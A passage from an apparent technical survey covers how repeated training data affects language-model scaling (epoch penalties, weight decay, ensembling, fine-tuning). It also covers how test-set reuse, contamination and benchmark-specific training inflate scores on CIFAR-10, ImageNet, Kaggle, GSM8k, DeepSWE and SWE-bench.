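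On a fixed collection of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The formula also predicts a fall, but a steeper one, from 15 to about 2. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number barely changed, whereas the formula predicts a 19% drop each time both double. The one-parameter formula therefore predicts the direction of the effect reasonably well, but its size only roughly.

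It also leaves out how the repetitions are arranged. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each portion of the text several times before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the same repetitions over the whole training run.

### Testing the penalty

Lovelace and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs. They recorded the loss at the end of each run and did not use early stopping, which would have hidden the rise in loss. The one-parameter penalty explained 95% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for gradual decay. It also did better than gradual decay on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, which were not used to design it. On a more heavily filtered collection of web text, P changed by only 5%.

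A formula can fit earlier training runs well and still predict the best settings for new ones poorly, so Lovelace and colleagues used each law to calculate the best model size and number of epochs for a given budget, then trained a model with those settings. The table lists the parameters and epochs calculated from each law, followed by the model's perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

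| Unique tokens, operations | Chinchilla law | Gradual decay | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

The penalty law did best every time because its predictions favored larger models and fewer epochs. The last two rows use the same amount of text, and a developer who followed either older law would have doubled the compute and ended with a worse model.

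The recommended models also scored best on average over 19 language tasks, but that evidence is weaker. When Lovelace and colleagues later retrained the best model in the middle row for another experiment, its perplexity hardly changed, but its task score fell to the level of the other two.

Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice in 2023, to prefer smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the single-epoch scaling law behind that advice. Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted the law to another team's training runs, and it explained only 71% of the variation in their own single-epoch results. Refitting the law to those results raised that share to 99% and reversed the advice.

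The best model size and number of epochs still depend on the setup. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, whereas 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs worked best here. Chai and Xiong's experiments did not cover models that large with so little text.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and works much like the penalty on large weights in the two-weight example. Developers of language models usually set its strength to 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments with it set to 1.0, and P fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. With all the constants refitted, the best number of epochs for the 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens rises from about 8 to about 16.

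Stronger weight decay raised the loss of models trained for one epoch at every compute budget, so it helps only when repetition would do more harm. With 250 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, the strong and usual settings gave similar results. With about three times the compute, the best model reached a perplexity of 20.3 under strong weight decay and 23.1 under the usual setting. A strength of 3.0 almost eliminated the penalty, cutting P to a twenty-ninth of its usual value, but it also raised the floor E from 1.84 to 2.79, an increase that is rarely worth accepting.

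Kim and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion when they tested how low the loss could go with 200 million training tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 300 million parameters first improved with more epochs and then got worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each model. The lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

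They then tuned weight decay together with the other two settings. The best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value and was highest for the largest models. Loss now fell steadily as model size increased, and a curve fitted to the losses at four model sizes levels off at 3.43. This matches the expectation of Muennighoff and colleagues that regularisation could prevent the rise in loss.

The formula for the best number of epochs roughly matches the tuned settings. With the constants for strong weight decay, it gives 14 epochs for 300 million parameters and 9 for 600 million, while the search by Kim and colleagues ended at 16 and 8. They used different text and training settings, so some of the agreement may be luck.

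If the best weight decay depends on model size, a study that holds it fixed will overstate how much repetition harms large models. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of the penalty law in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. They computed the best loss achievable under the law at each compute budget and found that, for 100 million unique tokens, it falls until around 10¹⁸ operations and then rises. The rise indicates a flaw, because a developer can always leave extra compute unused.

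Baron and colleagues tuned the settings for 110 combinations of text, model size and epochs, and fitted a rule to the results. The rule increases weight decay by about 58% when the number of epochs doubles, 32% when model size doubles, and 83% when the amount of unique text halves. This lowered the loss considerably and delayed the point at which it began to rise, but the loss still eventually rose when they trained the recommended models at the largest budgets.

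### Averaging several models

A developer can also spend the extra compute on an ensemble, by training several models from different random starting weights and averaging their predictions. Yang, Miao and Bordelon explain why this helps with repeated data in particular. In a simplified model with squared errors, the error of an ensemble of M members is

shared error + (individual error − shared error)/M

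The members of an ensemble share some of their error because they trained on the same data. The rest differs from model to model, and averaging reduces it. In the analysis, only this second part keeps growing late in training, so extra epochs do less harm to a larger ensemble, which can often train for longer. The result holds when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, which is also the worst case in the linear theory. The growth occurs even if the labels contain no noise, because each model builds its predictions from its own random features.

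As the theory suggests, averaging the language models reduced the late rise in held-out loss. Four models together reached a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute.

When Kim and colleagues trained ensembles on their 200 million tokens, three models with 300 million parameters each were enough to bring the loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Large ensembles did better when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, even though these settings would have made a single model worse. The table lists the estimated lowest loss for each approach.

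| Approach | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best size and epochs | 3.75 |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

Only the first value comes from a trained model. The others are extrapolated from at most four model sizes and a few ensemble members, and the last is extrapolated twice. Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual approach would need 5.2 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual approach would with 3.75 times as much text, so most of the gain does not depend on the extrapolation.

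An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but developers can avoid much of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues had eight models jointly generate text and trained a new model on that text together with the original. The new model was the size of one member and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size.

The best ensemble was also more accurate, beating the best model with the usual weight decay by 9% on average across three question-answering benchmarks. Kim and colleagues ran these benchmarks only after choosing their methods by held-out loss, so that choice could not have inflated the result.

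Baron and colleagues added the number of ensemble members to the penalty law and used it to plan training on 100 million tokens. With fixed settings and a single model, the loss fell to 3.35 at 10¹⁹ operations and then rose. With scaled weight decay and ensembling, the loss was 3.27 at that budget and below 3.20 at ten times that budget, where it was still falling. By their rule of thumb, a second model becomes worthwhile for this amount of text at about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a third at about 8 × 10¹⁹. Beyond that, model size and the number of epochs stay almost constant, and nearly all additional compute goes into more ensemble members.

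Changing what the model has to predict may also help. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, can overtake ordinary language models when both train on repeated data.

All of this evidence comes from small models and small amounts of text. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm that their exponents hold at the scale of the largest commercial models. Kim and colleagues tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens and found gains of similar size across that range.

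### Repetition in fine-tuning

After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. For models that reason at length, these examples are problems with long written-out solutions, which are expensive to collect. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* that training repeatedly on a few of these examples can work much better than training once on many.

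They fixed the number of training steps at 51,200, with one example per step, and varied the number of distinct examples. They then tested the models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Olmo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 17% after one epoch on 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 epochs on 1,600. They chose the learning rate to suit the single-epoch run, so it did not favour repetition. Two other models showed the same pattern.

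By the usual measure, the models trained repeatedly on the same examples had overfitted badly. They predicted every token of those examples correctly, and their loss on held-out solutions rose with more epochs. Yet their accuracy also rose with more epochs before levelling off.

Growing confidence can raise the loss without reducing accuracy, as with the image network that stayed 90% accurate while its test loss rose. Here the loss depends on the probability the model gives each token in one particular written solution. Suppose that solution calls the unknown x, though n would also lead to the right answer. If the model gives each letter a probability of 50%, the token x adds 0.7 nats to the loss. If many epochs of training have shifted the probabilities to 99% for n and 1% for x, it adds 4.6 nats. The benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model's confidence in its own way of writing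 does not lower its score.

Much of the gain may also have come from models finishing more of their solutions. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their solutions within the length limit, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and unfinished solutions get no credit. If these rates apply to the two Olmo runs above, the single-epoch model got about 70% of its finished answers right, and the model trained on repeated data got about 44% right. This difference does not show that repetition made the reasoning worse, because the problems a model finishes are probably easier. But the figures do suggest that the examples mainly taught the model to finish long solutions.

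Repetition may work so differently in pre-training and fine-tuning because the model starts the two stages with different amounts of knowledge. Pre-training starts from random weights, so the model has to learn about language and the world from the text, and new text has much to add. Chai and Xiong found that, at equal compute, a second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, and later epochs were worth less. By the time a model is fine-tuned, it already has most of the knowledge it needs, and a few hundred examples may be enough to show it a format. Consistent with this, training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has, but they leave the cause open.

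Kopiczko and colleagues' result does not show that repetition in fine-tuning is harmless. The smallest of their three models, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 29% after 8 epochs but only 12% after 128. The 128-epoch run also used far fewer examples (400 instead of 6,400), so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more epochs from that of less variety. They propose that developers stop adding epochs once the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly. The smallest model's accuracy had already begun to fall by that point, so this rule would have stopped its training slightly late.

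For other kinds of fine-tuning, held-out loss can still be a useful warning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) fine-tuned a model with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. After a certain number of epochs, loss on held-out text of the same kind rose. Mixing general web text back in lowered that loss by as much as having up to 1.87 times the specialised data would have. This also improved accuracy in models with 8 billion parameters, by up to 4.5% on web navigation and by 2% on questions in Basque.

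## What old models score on fresh test samples

Researchers can measure overfitting from the selection loop by scoring models that developers chose using an old test set on new items. In theory, reusing a test set could inflate scores by 30 points or more. In experiments that could isolate this effect, and where no model had trained on the test items, the inflation was seldom more than about two points.

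### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht and colleagues built their new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For CIFAR-10, they drew on Tiny Images, the large collection that the original pictures came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two of the researchers checked the labels, which paid students had done for the original dataset. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed each class. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

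Published models from about a decade of research all scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model had the correct label among its top five answers for 96% of the original images but 90% of the new ones, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

The order of the models hardly changed. Of the 15 models that the paper discusses individually, none moved more than three places. A straight line predicted the new accuracy well from the old one:

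- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. On CIFAR-10, a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images would therefore improve from about 79% to 88% on the new ones, reducing the difference between its scores from about 11 points to 7. A growing adaptivity gap would have widened that difference and pushed the slope below one, so Recht and colleagues conclude that the drops come mostly from the distribution gap.

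### Whether harder images could hide overfitting

A slope above one does not rule out overfitting, because harder images may lower a score of 98% by fewer points than a score of 85%.

Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of test difficulty that makes it possible to check. Suppose every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them through the bell curve of the normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, then

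Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − c

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2). The shift c is the same for every classifier. If later models had overfitted more, their shifts would be larger. The last column of the table applies the formula to some of the published accuracies.

| Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop | Shift c |
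|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 0.36 |

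On CIFAR-10, the shift is practically constant, although the drop in points ranges from 3 to 12.5. Harder images alone would explain both the drops and the steep slope. On ImageNet, the shift is slightly larger for the newer models. If PNASNet had shifted only as much as AlexNet, it would have scored 73.7% on the new images instead of 72.2%, so additional overfitting could account for about 1.5 points. But each new score has a sampling error of up to a point either way, and Recht and colleagues offer the difficulty model only as an illustration, so the 1.5 points may not be overfitting.

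Another experiment confirmed that the choice of images can easily change scores. Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and checked all the labels by hand. The sets differed in how often Mechanical Turk workers had selected the images as examples of their class. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set with a selection rate of 73%, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%. That 14-point range is as wide as the range among all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. But the selection rate does not fully explain the drop, because the original images had a rate of 71%, so the 73% set should have been about as easy for the models. It remained unclear why its images were harder. On CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models barely affected human accuracy.

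The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison can miss overfitting that affects every model equally. If years of tuning had inflated every model's score by three points, for example, the line would have moved down without changing its slope. Detecting such a constant loss requires new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions provide fresh test samples. The organisers randomly split the test set into a public and a private part, and participants submit predictions for all of it without knowing which items belong to which part. They see only their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, there is no distribution gap, and the difference between a submission's two scores estimates its adaptivity gap.

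In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that ranked submissions by accuracy, the average difference was mostly between −2 and +2 points and was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance.

Overfitting in practice can be far less than the worst case. One speech recognition contest received 24,263 submissions but had only 3,171 public test items. With almost eight submissions per item, the theoretical limits don't rule out any amount of overfitting, yet the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the private items than on the public ones. In another of the most popular contests, which asked participants to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored about one point lower on the private items,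 at accuracies of around 55%.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and all five had unusual test sets. One test set was not split properly at random. Another had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. In these five competitions, the gap was smaller among the very best submissions, whereas overfitting to the public score should have made it larger. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items as a reasonable protection.

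They did find signs of mild overfitting. For each submission, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the observed one. Improbably large gaps were most common in the top tenth of submissions and least common among first submissions, which teams built before seeing any feedback. We would expect this pattern if feedback caused some overfitting. But with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap is unlikely to arise by chance, so the effect can be real and still too small to matter.

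Roelofs and colleagues chose not to analyse changes in rank, because submissions with nearly equal scores swap places by chance. They still judge that overfitting did not change which submissions were among the top.

These results extend to research benchmarks only to a limited extent. Kaggle participants know that hidden items will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to tune their models to the public score. An ordinary leaderboard has no such final test. Comparing public and private scores also misses any flaw that the two sets of items share. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle contest to find artificial signals in radio telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of their labels and left the timestamps in place, so participants could work out the labels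 from the timestamps. A model that relied on the timestamps would do equally well on the public and private items and fail on any other data.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Researchers at Delft University of Technology deliberately produced overfitting and measured it. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, they trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified version of the MNIST digits called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from the GLUE collection. The language tasks are RTE (whether one text follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

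They used eight model designs per benchmark and repeated the following procedure 30 times for each:

1. Draw new training, validation and test sets at random from all the available data.
2. Train 30 versions of the model with random hyperparameters and random starting weights.
3. Pick the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score.
4. Subtract the test score of the first from the test score of the second.

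The result is the amount by which tuning on the test set inflates scores. The table gives the range of this inflation across the eight designs, followed by two effects on the ranking.

| Benchmark | Inflation (points) | Neighbouring pairs that swap if all models tune on the test set | Models (of 8) that rise if only they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | 0 | 3 |
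| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1 | 5 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | 0 | 5 |

The inflation was largest on RTE, which has the fewest examples (2,767 across all three sets), and smallest on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000. In 35 of the 40 cases, the inflation was smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same design.

Tuning all the models on the test set gave almost the same ranking as honest tuning and did not change the winner on any benchmark. The models in the two pairs that swapped places had differed by 0.30 and 0.14 points, far less than the variation between runs. Test tuning raised all the scores by similar amounts, so it produced roughly the constant loss that the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images could not have revealed. On all five benchmarks, the best model gained less than the worst, so test tuning slightly narrowed the gap between them.

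When the researchers tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues, the models tuned on the test set lost their extra points and did no better than the others, within the variation between runs.

Comparing a model tuned on the test set with an honestly tuned one is unfair, because tuning on the test set inflates the score. On MRPC, the language model BERT came seventh of eight with an honest score of 82.3%. Tuning on the test set raised its score to 83.8%, enough to overtake two honestly tuned rivals at 82.5% and 82.8%. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 models would have gained at least one place in this way. Some widely used code keeps whichever version of a model scores best on the same data that researchers then use for their reported results, so a newcomer who tunes honestly competes against inflated published scores. The Delft researchers suggest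 that authors disclose when they have tuned on the test set, so that others can compare scores fairly.

The experiment probably understates what determined tuning can do. Each design had only 30 random attempts per run, and none built on earlier results, whereas researchers learn from each score and from one another's papers.

### Newly written school arithmetic

The best-known early comparison for language models used GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without using language models. They called the set GSM1k and kept it private.

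The researchers took unusual care to make the new problems as difficult as the old ones. Writers saw three old problems and had to produce a new one that needed the same number of steps. A second person solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also matched the size of the answers, because language models make more mistakes with large numbers. When they hid one new problem among four old ones, people picked it out 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k, and so cannot have been trained on it, did about equally well on both sets, though one of them was too weak for its result to be good evidence.

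| Model | Old problems, GSM8k (%) | New problems, GSM1k (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral-7B) | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 |
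| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 |

The drops were largest among smaller open models and appeared in almost every release of the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. The same seven models led on both sets, but some rankings below them changed. Math-Shepherd scored 2.4 points above Claude 3 Opus on the old problems but 7 points below it on the new ones.

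Even the model families that consistently scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones kept improving on the new ones. From Phi-1.5 to Phi-2, the score rose by 24.2 points on the old set and 23.0 on the new one. From Phi-2 to the 4k version of Phi-3-medium, it rose by another 30.8 and 35.0 points. Over the whole period, the score rose slightly more on the new set than on the old one, so these results show neither decoupling nor diminishing returns.

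The size of a drop also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. With a different set, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL went from a 3.1-point gain to a 6.4-point drop. The pattern across model families held, but a drop of a few points for a single model is weak evidence of overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether contamination had caused the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned the old problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops despite assigning the problems a fairly low probability. Llemma, another model family, had a minimal drop even though its public training data contains a few GSM8k problems. Developers may also have trained on similar problems or chosen between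 versions of a model by their GSM8k scores, and both could have contributed to the drops alongside contamination.

### Examinations and coding tasks newer than the model

Writing and matching a thousand problems is expensive, but mathematics competitions supply new ones every year. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models on 2025 competitions, usually within hours or days of the event, and compared the results with scores on the 2024 editions. It used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty between the two years, since a model should place at about the same human percentile in both.

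Many models beat their expected scores on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American high-school contest, often by 10 to 20 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, did so by about 40 points. The gaps were much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition. Balunovic and colleagues attribute the difference to contamination, since training data is more likely to include the better-known contest. Model rankings were similar across different 2025 competitions, with correlations above 0.8. This makes the new rankings more credible, but it doesn't show whether the 2024 ranking was right.

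New competitions can include problems that resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, although these were mostly easy ones that did not affect the overall results.

A lower score on a newer exam can also have causes other than memorization. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a model that solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of those from 2025, which appeared after its training data ended. It finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones. When it finished, it was right on 90.3% of the old problems and all of the new ones. It also correctly answered 6.6% of the old problems on which it never finished, probably from memory, but those answers account for only about 2.5 of the 22 points between the two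 scores. The paper attributes the rest to harder or less familiar problems, though having seen a problem before might also help a model finish.

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), models earned higher marks for written proofs of olympiad problems from before their training cutoffs than for proofs of later ones. The difference was 1.01 marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. All three did better on older International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but the effect was mixed or reversed on some other contests, so differences in difficulty must have played a part.

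In coding, new tasks spread the models much further apart. The company Datacurve built a benchmark called DeepSWE from 113 programming tasks. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public code of the projects concerned, which limits contamination. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* compares the results with those on SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark on which the leading developers' models were within 30 points of one another. On DeepSWE, the range was 70 points:

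| Model | DeepSWE score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but collapsed on DeepSWE. VentureBeat takes this as a sign that some mid-tier models had been overperforming on easier tasks. However, DeepSWE's tasks are long and difficult, and a weaker model could fail all of them without having overfitted. Unlike GSM1k, DeepSWE does not match the difficulty of the older benchmark, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot separate overfitting from a distribution gap.

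By November 2026, DeepSWE was itself a familiar test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an experiment with MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Kimi's lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and some of the altered tasks may be harder than the originals.

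Comparisons like Kaggle's, with old and new items from the same source, are rare for language models. One attempt is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has access to all the questions and solutions except a held-out set of 50. For the hardest level, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an evaluation on 48 problems, 28 that OpenAI has and 20 that Epoch AI withholds. This split removes most of the distribution gap, but each withheld problem counts for five percentage points of that group's score, so comparing the two groups could reveal only a very large inflation.

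### Models that may have trained on the test items

The image, Kaggle and test-tuning studies all support the conclusion that when developers use a test set only to choose between models, the models that score higher on it are almost always better on fresh items too, and the inflation is small if the test set is large. None of these studies found decoupling. Their evidence is mostly from classification tasks, and from developers who were trying to build good models. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle, write that these findings deeply surprised them.

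That conclusion depends on a score giving developers little information about the answers. On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, one score gives at most 10 bits, while the full set of answers contains 2,000. A model that trains on the test items can learn all of the answers at once, so the reassuring results from image classifiers do not extend to contaminated models.

In an extreme example, *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) deliberately overfitted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to benchmark data. GPT-2 then scored 96.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The top model on the public leaderboard used for comparison scored 80.9%, although it is clearly the better model.

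Real models can also contain large parts of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models (models after pre-training but before fine-tuning) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them continue writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 80% of GSM8k. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 0.8% of GSM8k.

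The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those items without having seen them. On GSM8k, it cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that ERNIE was right on about 86% of the problems it did not reproduce. The 86% may be too high, since a model may have trained on an item without being able to recite it. Determining whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four would therefore require new questions.

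## What language-model leaderboards show

In the 2010s, researchers who competed on ImageNet trained their models on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, so a higher score had to come from a model's design, its training method or luck with the test set. Developers of large language models each assemble their own training data, mostly from the web. They change it between releases and seldom publish it, so two models on a leaderboard may differ more in their data than in anything else.

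A web crawl can bring a benchmark's questions and answers into a model's training data, along with the forum posts and code that discuss them. Developers can also shape the data on purpose, for example by adding thousands of exam-style questions. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

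### Practising for the test

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much of language models' apparent progress came from training on the kind of question in the test. It compared more than 50 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and GSM8k (school arithmetic), and split them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after.

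Newer models often use more computing power, which would give them higher scores anyway. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted

A = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to train it, and r is roughly the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, more compute doesn't raise accuracy. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one trained with the same compute. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and more than twice that on GSM8k.

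The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before the MMLU test and about 600,000 arithmetic problems with worked solutions before GSM8k. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ, the newer models' measured advantage at equal compute, fell to roughly zero on both benchmarks. Models trained with more compute still did better, so the adjustment didn't remove progress that came from scale.

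Fine-tuning also lowered the threshold c. Some models that had seemed too small to beat guessing on MMLU could do so after fine-tuning, so the apparently sudden emergence of this ability in larger models was partly due to preparation for the test.

Practice on 600,000 arithmetic problems may teach arithmetic as well as how to take an arithmetic test. It could therefore let older models catch up and hide a real difference, if newer models had become better at mathematics through better general training. This concern is weaker for MMLU, which asks about dozens of subjects that the practice questions could not have covered in full. Another experiment also suggests that newer models benefited from practice with the format. On two other sets of questions, they had little advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by its probability, but they pulled ahead when the same questions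 had lettered options, as in MMLU.

A model trained on multiple-choice questions will also do better on new MMLU questions, so its score is an accurate estimate of its population performance. This is therefore neither diminishing returns nor decoupling, as defined here. But it is a mistake to conclude from the score that the model is better than one without that training.

### SWE-bench Verified

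SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a user's report of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The model gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The tests for the problem came with the developers' fix.

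OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench tasks to track how well models can act on their own, one of the risks it monitors under its Preparedness Framework. But some of the tests rejected correct solutions and some issue descriptions were too vague, so scores could understate what models could do. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks, which OpenAI kept after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699.

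Scores on the new benchmark rose quickly. In the table, a "scaffold" is the software that lets a model open files, edit them and run commands.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SWE-Agent scaffold | 23 |
| GPT-4o, Agentless scaffold | 33.2 |
| Claude 3.7 | 62.3 |
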